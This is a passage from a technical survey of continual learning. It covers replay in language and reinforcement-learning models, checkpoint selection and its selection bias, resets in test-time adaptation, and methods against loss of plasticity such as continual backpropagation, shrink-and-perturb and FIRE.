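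Moving most of the replay to the second phase raised accuracy by 2.3 points even when the total amount of replay was not reduced. The balanced final phase may have corrected a bias towards the newest classes. The results are averages over three ways of splitting the classes into tasks, reported without standard deviations, and they cover only image classification.

### Replay and capacity in language models

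Marek and colleagues asked when a language model can learn something new without forgetting. They first trained a model with 2 million weights on four simple tasks in sequence, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. With plain training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one, but replaying examples it had generated itself eliminated the forgetting.

In a larger test, a 205-million-weight model was trained on general web text and then on mathematics. Replay greatly reduced forgetting, and replaying generated text worked as well as replaying the original data. With a low-rank adapter and no replay, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning, so limiting how a model can change does not always protect what it has already learned.

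Replay also needs spare capacity in the model. Marek and colleagues trained small models mainly on English and then on Spanish, with a KL penalty on text the models had generated. A model that had seen 20 tokens per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but one that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. The second model had 6 million weights, so at a typical capacity of two to four bits per weight it could store at most about 24 million bits from its 100 billion tokens of training text. The difference may be partly because the less-trained model had less English to forget, but in a further test larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started with the same loss.

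The form of the replay loss made a large difference when Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They did not have the model's original training data, so they prompted the model with only the marker that begins a document, and it generated texts that resembled that data. A KL penalty on these texts almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of general knowledge and science. The same penalty worked equally well on the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. But training the model to predict the next token of the OLMo data caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token training taught the model a new distribution, whereas the KL penalty only preserved its existing predictions.

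Replay also allowed high learning rates, which get a model to the new task's target in fewer steps but normally cause more forgetting. Apart from the Verilog test, the models had at most 205 million weights, and most of the experiments involved a single new task.

### Forgetting on one fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting even if the training problems never change. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that learn from their own attempts at a fixed set of problems. As in Fast-Slow Training, a group of attempts with equal rewards provides no learning signal, so the problems that influence training change as the model improves. The answers it learns from also change.

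To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and trained fresh copies of the starting models to imitate them. They trained one copy on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. The original order led to more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. With a 3-billion-weight Llama model on programming problems, success rates fell an average of 12.4 points below each problem's earlier best in the original order and 4.3 points when shuffled. The original order produced higher peaks in all six cases, but a lower final success rate in four.

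Shuffling is impossible during a real run because it requires answers the model has not yet written. Shen and colleagues therefore stored each verified success and added its log-likelihood to the training objective with a weight of 0.1. Replay favoured problems on which the model had recently done badly, with a waiting period so that the same problem would not return too often. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-weight model on competition mathematics:

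| | Standard training | With replay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success rate before training | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Average gain to each problem's peak | 28.2 points | 22.1 points |
| Average fall from that peak | 17.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Final success rate | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | 68.8% | 75.5% |

The final rate equals the starting rate plus the gain minus the fall. Replay reduced the gain by 6.1 points and the fall by 13.0, so the final rate was 6.9 points higher. Replay also reduced forgetting in seven of eight combinations of model and subject, and raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts in all eight. On mathematics and programming, that share still ended slightly below its level before training.

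The exception on forgetting was a set of letter-and-digit puzzles. With standard training, the model forgot little on these because it hadn't learned much, and it stopped improving within about 150 steps. It no longer produced any correct answers to some puzzles it had once solved, so it had nothing to relearn them from. Replay supplied the lost answers, and the final success rate was 58.6%, compared with 31.8% under standard training.

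Shen and colleagues also compared replay with a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model. On mathematics, the penalty reduced learning and still allowed more forgetting than replay did. On programming, where the starting model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, a strong penalty preserved that ability but sharply limited improvement. The penalty is poorly suited to preserving skills that emerge during training, because the starting model lacks them, while a replay buffer can add each new success as it appears. At high learning rates, standard training collapsed. The penalty did not reliably prevent this, but training with replay remained stable.

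Another remedy was to compare the reward for each attempt with the average of the last 64 or 128 rewards on the same problem. The model could then learn from a group of attempts that all failed, if it had succeeded before. It had a higher success rate on programming problems than with standard training, but forgot more than with replay. Using past rewards can discourage the current failures, but it does not show the model the solution it has lost.

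## Choosing, averaging and returning to saved checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the learner's weights. Saving one requires only storage and, unlike penalties and replay, does not change the training itself. Its effect on the learner depends on how the developer uses it.

### Three uses of a saved copy

A developer can deploy the best checkpoint while training continues from the latest weights. Users are then unaffected if training collapses. Deploying the checkpoint doesn't change the training run, so the learner can still recover or find something better.

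Rollback returns training to an earlier checkpoint. This undoes a collapse at once but discards whatever the model learned after that checkpoint. If the data, their order and the settings stay the same, training will repeat the path that led to the collapse.

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints into one model cancels errors that differ between them. Like keeping the best checkpoint, averaging does not affect the learner unless training continues from the averaged model or uses it as a guide.

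The two-loss learner from the section on poor solutions can illustrate all three. It starts at −1, where its old loss is zero, and training on the new loss alone takes it past the better solution at 1.10, where the sum of the two losses is lowest, and on to 2. With a step size of 0.01, it reaches 1.10 after 120 steps. A developer who saves a checkpoint every ten steps and tests each one on both kinds of data can choose the one saved at 1.10, even though training continues past it.

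Suppose the developer instead trains on both losses but returns the learner to −1 whenever the old loss exceeds 0.5. The learner crosses that limit at about −0.54, returns to −1 and repeats the same climb, so it never reaches the better solution beyond the hump.

Averaging works well for checkpoints that are close together but can fail for those far apart. The checkpoints at 0.9 and 1.1 each have a loss of about 0.04 on the old task, and their average, at 1, has a loss of zero. The checkpoints at −1 and 1 also have zero loss on the old task, but their average, at 0, has a loss of 1.

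### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a run produces $K$ checkpoints that all have the same true accuracy $p$, and the developer scores each on $n$ independent items. The best score will then be about

$$p + c_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where the square root is the standard error of one score and $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 checkpoints, $c_K$ is 1.87. With a true accuracy of 70% and 500 items, the standard error is 2.05 points, so the best score will be around 73.8%, nearly 4 points too high. More checkpoints make the error worse, and more items reduce it:

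| Checkpoints compared | Overstatement with 500 items | Overstatement with 5,000 items |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |

Developers usually score every checkpoint on the same items, so the scores rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.75, the overstatement for 20 checkpoints and 500 items halves to 1.9 points.

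The remedy is a separate test set. The developer chooses a checkpoint on the validation set, then scores only that checkpoint, once, on items not used in the choice. In the example, the checkpoint's expected score is 70% again. A developer who tests several checkpoints this way and reports the highest result is using the test set as a second validation set.

Selection still helps if the checkpoints differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints will score about 5.3 points above the average, and roughly half of that lead, 2.6 points, will reflect higher true accuracy.

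In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Fengze Jia (2026) applied this rule to a robot-control network. He had compressed a 12-layer network to eight layers, and the smaller one could no longer put an eggplant in a basket in simulation. To repair it, he trained it for 10,000 more steps, with half of each batch drawn from successful attempts by the original network. He divided the starting layouts into a selection set and a held-out set, with 36 trials in each, and chose a checkpoint before running any held-out trials.

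| Network | Successes on selection set | Successes on held-out set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, 12 layers | 19 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Repaired, step 6,000 | 20 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Repaired, step 8,000 (chosen) | 24 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Repaired, step 10,000 | 20 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

The chosen checkpoint's success rate fell from 67% to 50% on the held-out set. Selection error could explain the drop, but the network may also have specialised in the selection layouts, since the successful attempts used for training came from them. However, the neighbouring checkpoints had trained on the same layouts and did not do worse on the held-out set, which suggests that much of the chosen checkpoint's lead was luck. With 36 trials, each success rate has a standard error of about 8 points, even if the trials are independent. Jia reported the 18 successes of the checkpoint he had chosen and concluded that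 it matched the original network but was no better.

### What the validation tasks decide

Which checkpoint counts as best also depends on the validation set. Suppose that learners A and B from the first section were two checkpoints of one run, with A at 60% on the old task and 85% on the new one, and B at 89% and 55%. A would score higher on a validation set with only new tasks, and B on one with only old tasks. With equal weights, A leads by half a point, well within sampling error. Giving the old task 60% of the weight puts B ahead, by 75.4% to 70%. The developer therefore sets the trade-off between stability and plasticity when choosing the validation tasks, even if the training method is supposed to control it.

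Selecting checkpoints by validation score does not protect an ability that the validation set leaves out. Before the repair, Fengze Jia's compressed network had passed every offline check and kept 99.6% of the original's accuracy at predicting gripper movements on recorded data. In simulation, it failed all 72 trials, while the original succeeded in 40. The offline score could not have revealed this failure.

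The rule for choosing a checkpoint can also change how well a method appears to preserve old abilities. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere*, trained language models to write code and used KL divergence to measure how far the models' predictions on mathematics questions drifted from the original model's. Their method, ATLAS, adds a small trainable branch to one layer and limits the branch's output according to how the original model represented mathematics questions.

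In one comparison, Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 43 coding validation problems. With ATLAS, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 71.4% on the coding test, up from 50.9% at the start. Its drift on mathematics was 68% lower than with two earlier methods, LoRA-Null and OPLoRA, at almost the same coding score.

Their main comparison sets a coding requirement $k$ and takes the smallest drift among all checkpoints that meet it:

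$$D(k) = \min_{i:\, a_i \ge k} d_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the number of coding problems that checkpoint $i$ solves, and $d_i$ is its drift. When checkpoints were required to solve between 148 and 160 of the 224 test problems, ATLAS drifted on average only 12% to 15% less than the same two methods. The difference from the earlier result likely arose because a coding-only validation loss picked checkpoints of the earlier methods that had drifted much further than their coding scores required. The second rule also has a weakness. It uses test results to find the best checkpoint, which makes every method look better than it would to a developer who had to choose a checkpoint in advance.

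### Snapshots compared with further training

Whether to stop at a good checkpoint depends on what further training would do. Zeyu Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, tested this on small networks that show grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples thousands of steps before it learns to answer new ones. Accuracy can collapse after that. In one run it fell from 98.4% to 68.5% within 200 steps, but it was back to 97.6% at the next test, 50 steps later, so rolling back at the low point would have been unnecessary.

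In the main experiments, Jia saved a snapshot once a network's validation accuracy passed a threshold at two checks in a row. He then continued training from it in several ways. Standard training kept the full learning rate. Partly frozen training did the same but fixed the input and output layers. Consolidated training let the learning rate decay quickly, so the learning rates summed over all steps came to 0.02 instead of 1.5 or 3. Consolidation here means making the weights change less, without a separate slow store.

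In the runs with a 95% threshold, the networks learned arithmetic with remainders. In the runs with a 70% threshold, they learned a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, and the snapshots came early, at about 72% accuracy. Each entry shows the largest fall, in points, followed by the final accuracy on test data, averaged over 6 to 12 runs.

| Network and data | Snapshot | Standard | Partly frozen | Consolidated |
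|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic, one layer | 99.2% | 22.1, then 99.8% | 0.6, then 99.4% | 0.1, then 99.6% |
| Arithmetic, two layers | 97.8% | 80.6, then 90.2% | 65.2, then 98.9% | 0.2, then 98.6% |
| Permutations, less data | 72.0% | 11.9, then 73.6% | 10.7, then 73.8% | 0.2, then 77.9% |
| Permutations, more data | 71.8% | 3.7, then 82.1% | 2.3, then 78.2% | 0.2, then 78.3% |

Training beyond a late snapshot gained little, since the snapshot alone was within about a point of the best final result in both arithmetic tests. Standard training also temporarily reduced the two-layer network's accuracy to 19%. Freezing that network's input and output layers hardly helped because most of the damage was in the internal layers. When accuracy was at its lowest, Jia restored only the internal layers from the snapshot, which raised it from 19% to 66%. Restoring only the input and output layers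 left it at 12%.

Stopping training at an early snapshot meant missing later gains. Consolidated runs still improved by about 6 points after the snapshot in both permutation tests. With less data, they ended above the standard runs. With more data, standard training gained about 10 points, so consolidation gave up nearly 4 points of improvement to avoid a drop of nearly 4 points. A developer could have reached the higher final accuracy without exposing anyone to the drop by using the snapshot while standard training continued.

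Jia also developed a more elaborate form of consolidation that responds to progress. It sets the learning rate to

$$\eta = \eta_0\,(1 - A_{val})\,a$$

where $\eta_0$ is the original rate, $A_{val}$ is the validation accuracy, and $a$ is an activity level between 0 and 1 that decays when the validation loss stops improving. At 80% accuracy and an activity of 0.5, the rate is a tenth of the original. The method also changes how the optimiser, a variant of Adam, scales its steps to recent gradients. Once a network has solved its task, the gradients shrink, so a later gradient of ordinary size can cause a very large step. Jia's method makes the optimiser forget earlier, larger gradients more slowly, which keeps such steps small.

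He compared the methods on 58 runs of two-layer networks with early snapshots, using a strict return rule. The developer received the snapshot if validation accuracy ever fell by more than one point, and the final weights otherwise.

| Training after the snapshot | Largest fall | Final accuracy | Accuracy under the return rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 20.5 points | 84.7% | 73.3% |
| Reduced learning rate on a fixed schedule | 2.8 points | 87.1% | 78.3% |
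| Jia's consolidation | 0.2 points | 84.9% | 84.9% |

Under the return rule, consolidation beat standard training by 11.6 points, but the two methods' final accuracies were almost the same. Accuracy fell by more than a point at some stage in every standard run, so the rule always returned the snapshot and discarded an average of 11.4 points of later improvement. Training with a reduced learning rate ended 2.3 points above consolidation, although both used about the same total learning rate. Jia acknowledges this shortfall, which reached 6 points on his largest network. The return rule is reasonable if people use the model throughout training and cannot tolerate a drop in accuracy, but if only the final model matters, it discards good models because their accuracy fell earlier in training.

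Further standard training did not always help. In a version of the arithmetic task with images of handwritten digits, it ended at 87.0%, compared with 87.6% for the snapshot and 90.4% for consolidation. The study's networks were all small, with at most 1.6 million weights, so it is uncertain how often large models recover from such falls.

### Returning to the original model

Choosing a checkpoint by its score requires labelled examples, which may not be available once the model is in use. In test-time adaptation, an image classifier keeps adjusting its weights to the unlabelled images it receives, for instance as the weather changes from fog to rain. A basic method, Tent, trains the model to be more confident in its own predictions. This can help for a while, but wrong predictions also become more confident, and the errors build up.

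Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) showed in *RDumb* that continual adaptation can fail badly. They built streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption, such as blur or noise, gradually gave way to another, and compared existing methods with a very simple one, also called RDumb. It adapts the model using the rule from an earlier method, ETA, and returns it to its original weights every 1,000 steps. EATA uses the same rule with a penalty for moving away from the original weights, and CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step.

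| Method | Accuracy on streams of medium difficulty | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| Tent | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| CoTTA | 7.7% | 19.1% |
| ETA | 1.1% | 25.8% |
| EATA | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| RDumb | 38.9% | 37.9% |

Most methods eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. The penalty in EATA prevented this for the standard network, but not for a vision transformer, which scored 38.5% with EATA, 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% with RDumb. The penalty also slowed adaptation. ETA, which lacks the penalty, beat EATA by two points on a shorter benchmark where ETA did not collapse.

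Returning to the original weights lowered accuracy only slightly because the model quickly relearned what it lost. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 steps. If accuracy averages 4 points below its peak during those steps, returning every 1,000 steps lowers average accuracy by 0.8 points, and returning every 250 steps lowers it by 3.2 points. Press and colleagues measured accuracies of 46.7% and 44.4% at these two intervals, a difference of 2.3 points, which is consistent with the estimated difference of 2.4. Accuracy was almost the same for all intervals between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. A model that needed thousands of steps to adapt would lose far more at each return, so the result does not carry over to skills that take long training.

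Later work tried to keep more of what the model had learned. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that a fixed interval suits changes that come at regular times, and that accuracy drops sharply after each full return. Their method returns the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, an early sign of collapse. If $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$, based on its average outputs over a batch, the concentration is

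$$C = \sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With two classes, $C$ is −0.69 when the model favours neither and −0.33 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%. When $C$ rises above its running average, the method returns only some of the layers to their saved state. On the hardest of the 2023 streams, Lim and colleagues improved on the best earlier accuracy by 44% in relative terms. Their full method also penalises changes to important weights and adjusts its settings during use, so the timing of the returns accounts for only part of this improvement. $C$ could also trigger a needless return if the images themselves suddenly came mostly from one class.

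### When an average guides the learner

Many test-time methods use averaging to prevent collapse. A "student" model adapts to the images, and a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's, supplies the student's training targets. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, show that this only delays collapse. The teacher follows the student by the two-speed update, usually with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so after 5,000 steps the original weights make up less than 1% of the average. The rest comes from past students, so the teacher absorbs their errors and passes them back to the student through the targets.

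Sójka and colleagues tested an alternative, a teacher that never changes. They used the training loss from CoTTA, without that method's other safeguards, and ran it on a standard sequence of corrupted images once and then 20 times in a row. The model scored 18.0% without adaptation.

| Teacher | Average accuracy, one pass | Average accuracy, 20 passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Running average of the student | 27.3% | 7.9% |
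| Original model, fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% |

Across four complete methods, five long benchmarks and two batch sizes, models collapsed in 21 of 40 cases with the averaged teacher and in three with the fixed teacher. However, the fixed teacher's stability can also limit adaptation. With all its safeguards and batches of 64 images, CoTTA reached 52.8% over the 20 passes with the averaged teacher but only 35.4% with the fixed one. A slower average, with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, also beat the fixed teacher over 20 passes but fell far below it over 100 passes. The right averaging speed therefore depends on how long the model will run, which developers often cannot know in advance.

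In the long tests by Sójka and colleagues, RDumb had the highest average accuracy of all the methods, 53.3%, with batches of 64 images. With batches of ten, it averaged 46.2%, behind the best fixed-teacher method at 48.8%. On one benchmark of drawings and other kinds of picture, it scored 51.5%, below the 54.7% of the model that never adapted. Returning to the original weights stops errors from building up over a long run, but the adaptation between returns can still lower accuracy.

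## Loss of plasticity and the resets used against it

Even without any constraint protecting what it learned before, a network can fail to improve, because long training may have left its weights in a state from which it learns badly. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, argue that the small random weights a new network starts with have properties that make learning easy, and that training gradually destroys these properties.

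### What long training does to a network

Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every example, its slope is always zero too, so gradient descent can't change its incoming weights and the unit is dead. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels scrambled differently. With a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the units had died by the end.

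The weights also grew steadily. Large weights can make the loss far more sharply curved in some directions than in others, a problem known as poor conditioning. For example, on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$, gradient descent diverges in $x$ at any step size above 0.02. At 0.01, $x$ reaches its best value in one step, but $y$ moves only 1% of the remaining distance per step and takes 69 steps to get halfway. If both curvatures were 1, a step size of 1 would reach the minimum in one step.

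A third change is that the units' outputs become more alike. Let $p_k$ be the share of a layer's output that comes from its $k$-th independent pattern (formally, the singular values scaled to add up to one). The effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern accounts for 97% of the total strength and the other three for 1% each, the effective rank is only 1.18, and the network starts the next task with little more than one useful feature.

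L2 regularisation, or weight decay, stops the growth by pulling every weight towards zero at each step, but it can also freeze weights. *On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning*, by Zilly, Achille and colleagues, studies weights that affect the output only through their product, $w_1 w_2 w_3$. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other two. If all three equal $w$ and the error signal is 1, the gradient has size $w^2$, while a decay of strength 0.001 has size $0.001w$. Below $w = 0.001$ the decay is always larger than the gradient, so all three weights shrink to zero and stay there. When Zilly and colleagues freed such weights in a network trained on blurred pictures, its later accuracy on sharp ones rose from 83.1% to 88.7%, although the 83.1% figure varied widely between runs. For networks trained on ImageNet and then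 on other image sets, the gain was at most 1.5 percentage points.

Changes in dead units, weight size and effective rank do not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, scored about the same on all three measures as networks trained without any added method, yet they lost more plasticity.

### The primacy bias and the long task sequences

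Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can overfit its first experiences and then learn poorly from later ones, a problem they called the primacy bias. In their most extreme test, they let a simulated four-legged runner collect 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone before resuming normal training. The agent had still not recovered almost a million steps later.

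An agent that behaves badly also collects bad data, and that alone might explain such a failure. To test this, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that was failing because it made nine updates per step and gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights. The new agent improved rapidly and nearly reached the best possible performance. It also collected its own experience, so the old data may not account for all of the improvement, but they were clearly good enough to learn from. In another task, a stuck agent had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts and still learned nothing from them.

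Dohare and colleagues found that plasticity also declines over long sequences of ordinary tasks. They paired ImageNet classes to make thousands of two-class tasks of similar difficulty, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, at any step size tested.

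In a second test, a network received five more CIFAR-100 classes at a time and kept the data for all earlier classes. It did better at first than a new network trained on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes and ended with 5% lower accuracy. The performance of a simulated ant learning to walk on a floor with constant friction improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed every episode. Adam made the loss of plasticity worse in the MNIST tests, while weight decay reduced it.

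### Whether larger language models escape

These networks were small by current standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (June 2026) tested eight transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded it. They measured the area under the copy's loss curve, which is smaller when the model learns faster.

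All eight models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onwards, and the 83-million-weight model only after the seventh. The largest first improved by more than 1.5%, because knowledge of other languages helped. The decline was small enough that differences between the languages could hide it, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues made extra measurements after similar languages only, and smoothed the results. The turning points fit the formula

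$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token tasks before decline begins. Making a model ten times larger delays the decline by a factor of 6.7. The last two rows of the table extrapolate beyond the models tested.

| Weights | Tasks before decline | Tokens before decline | Tokens per weight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 million | 4.5 | 23 billion | 4,500 |
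| 106 million | 56 | 280 billion | 2,700 |
| 314 million | 138 | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

Scale therefore postpones the decline but doesn't prevent it, and a developer who increases training data in proportion to model size gets closer to the turning point with each larger model. The extrapolation agrees with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that one-billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, while seven-billion-weight models showed no consistent decline after the same amount of training. But eight small models, two of them well off the fitted line, are weak evidence for predictions about models 20 times the size of the largest one tested.

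The three smallest models trained this way on a constant mixture of all eight languages also declined, so the decline did not require abrupt changes of language. The 27-million-weight model fell below its first Vietnamese result after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when it trained on one language at a time.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause of the loss of plasticity. In the 106-million-weight model, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning got worse. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-weight model, which lost the most plasticity, showed no increase in nearly inactive units after the fifth cycle.

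Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, identify a bottleneck in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. Every learning signal passes back through it. If $g$ is the difference between the right answer and the model's probabilities, and $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix, the layer transmits

$$R = \frac{\lVert W^\top g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

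When $R$ falls from 4 to 1, the signal that reaches the layers below is halved. Ren and colleagues trained models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text. $R$ declined for mathematics, programming and general questions, and the models learned these more slowly, but neither change appeared for biomedical text.

### Replacing little-used units

Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, replaces a few units at a time during ordinary training. It scores each unit by a running average of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

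$$u \leftarrow \eta u + (1-\eta)\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output, the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights and $\eta$ is 0.99. A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.5 contributes 0.05 at that step. After each training step, the method multiplies the number of eligible units by a small fraction $\rho$ and adds the result to a running count. When the count passes one, the method gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. A new unit is exempt from replacement for a set number of updates, because it would otherwise score lowest and be replaced next.

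In a layer of 512 units with $\rho = 10^{-5}$, this replaces one unit about every 200 updates. The network loses only that unit's small contribution, so performance does not drop much. The new unit cannot affect the output until training gives it outgoing weights. On CIFAR-100, the method eliminated the loss of plasticity and reached 76.1% accuracy on all 100 classes. Combined with slight weight decay, it kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps.

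Resetting units can make a network forget more of its old tasks. Jučas (2025), in *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation*, trained small networks on 2,500 scrambled-digit tasks and found that continual backpropagation caused more forgetting than plain training, weight decay, Adam, or shrinking weights and adding noise. The first task came back every 100 tasks, but even after 25 returns the networks retained it no better. A likely reason is that the score used to choose which units to reset covers only about the last 100 examples, so a unit that serves an old task looks useless. However, shortening that window reduced forgetting, so the choice of units must also go wrong in some other way. Replacing only half of a unit's weights kept full plasticity and slightly reduced forgetting of tasks seen once. The study is a bachelor's thesis with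 one dataset and settings tuned for plasticity, so it doesn't establish how much forgetting to expect elsewhere. Chua and colleagues' agents also did worse with continual backpropagation than with consolidation when their surroundings changed gradually.

### Shrinking weights and adding noise

Shrink and perturb changes every weight a little instead of a few units completely. It multiplies all weights by $1-\lambda$ and adds random noise, either at every step or when new data arrive. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, use a version in which the initial weights $\theta_0$ supply the randomness:

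$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\theta + \lambda\theta_0$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, the setting that worked best in all the image tests, the network keeps a fifth of each learned change, so a weight that started at 0.1 and grew to 2 drops to 0.48. In a network of rectified linear units without offsets, shrinking alone would scale all the outputs equally and leave the ranking of the answers intact, so only the added randomness disturbs what the network has learned.

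The noise can bring dead units back, but Dohare and colleagues found that too much of it made the loss of plasticity much worse and too little had no effect. With well-tuned noise, the method almost eliminated the loss on scrambled digits but only reduced it on CIFAR-100. In Han and colleagues' tests, accuracy did not drop sharply when they applied the method, but the networks ended up less accurate than those treated with FIRE.

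### Resetting the last layers

Nikishin and colleagues reset more of the network but kept all the stored experience. For Atari games, they gave the last of five layers new random weights every 20,000 steps. For simulated robots, every 200,000 steps they reset the last three of seven layers, or the whole network if it was small and read joint positions directly. The resets raised average scores by 26% on Atari and by 31% to 34% on the robot tasks when the best settings with resets were compared with the best settings without them.

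Performance collapses at each reset, but on a task where the original agent was already doing well, performance recovered within a few thousand steps. If recovery takes 4,000 steps out of every 200,000, the agent spends 2% of its time below its earlier level. Also emptying the store of past experience did great harm, so the quick recovery depends on having the old data. The benefit also depends on how heavily the agent reuses those data. Resets more than doubled the robot agent's score at 32 updates per step, but made no difference on Atari with a setting that gave less noisy training targets.

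Ren and colleagues restored the output layer of language models to its values from before the biomedical training. The models then learned new tasks better, and the gain was larger where $R$ had fallen further (rank correlation 0.83). Resetting the last four layers as well added little. The models still did not recover fully, and restoring the layer discards whatever it had learned, so Ren and colleagues treat the reset as a test of the mechanism rather than a method for deployed models.

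### Returning to a slow average

In 2024, Lee and colleagues proposed Hare and Tortoise, a method that uses two networks. The hare trains normally, while the tortoise keeps a slow moving average of the hare's weights. At intervals, the method resets the hare to the tortoise's weights.

Suppose a hare weight jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the tortoise copied into the hare every 1,000 steps. By the first copy, the tortoise weight has reached 0.63, so the copy removes 37% of the change. If the hare weight then goes straight back to 1, the next copy removes only 14%. The method therefore mostly keeps changes that last, and recovery after a copy takes as long as relearning what it removed.

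The average contains no new randomness, so copying it will probably not revive a unit that died long beforehand. The method suits damage that is recent compared with the averaging window. Repairing older damage requires returning to a fixed checkpoint.

### FIRE

Han and colleagues treat the reset as a calculation. For each weight matrix $W$, FIRE finds the nearest matrix $\widetilde{W}$ that neither stretches nor shrinks any direction:

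$$\min_{\widetilde{W}} \lVert W - \widetilde{W} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \widetilde{W}^\top \widetilde{W} = I$$

The solution is $W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$. If $W$ stretches one direction by a factor of 4 and shrinks another to 0.25, the new matrix scales both by 1. The network keeps the directions it has learned but loses their relative strengths. Under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, Han and colleagues prove that this lowers upper bounds on curvature and keeps units similarly active.

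Computing the solution exactly is slow, so FIRE approximates it. One version divides the matrix by its overall size and then repeatedly replaces each stretching factor $x$ with $1.5x - 0.5x^3$. In the example, the smaller factor starts at 0.06 and reaches 0.45 after five rounds and 1.00 after ten. The whole operation took 0.06 seconds on an image network, compared with 0.002 seconds for shrink and perturb.

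In the image tests, networks first trained on a tenth of the data and later received the rest. FIRE caused little or no drop in accuracy, while a full reset caused a sharp one. A single round of the approximation caused a large drop but ended at a similar accuracy. FIRE gave the best results with two of the three kinds of network. On the third, a vision transformer, it was beaten by a method that uses the new data to decide what to shrink.

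Han and colleagues also trained a language model with 100 million weights on Wikipedia text and then on a broader mixture. FIRE beat a tuned shrink and perturb, while a full reset did worse than no reset, because the model lost more by having to relearn the language than it gained from restored plasticity. All the tests gave the networks continued access to old data, so it is unknown how much a network forgets after FIRE without that access.

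### Finding out why a learner is stuck

A reset helps only if the weights are causing the problem, and every reset has a drawback. Three tests on copies of the learner can narrow down the cause. The order of the tests matters because an anchor can prevent a learner from using better data, and bad data would also hold back a fresh network.

1. **Remove the anchor.** Train a copy without the penalty or slow store, and at the normal learning rate if consolidation had reduced it. If the copy improves on the new data, the anchor was holding it back. Old performance still needs checking, since the two-loss learner escaped its anchor only to run past the good solution and forget the old task. If the copy stays stuck, the anchor is not the only obstacle.

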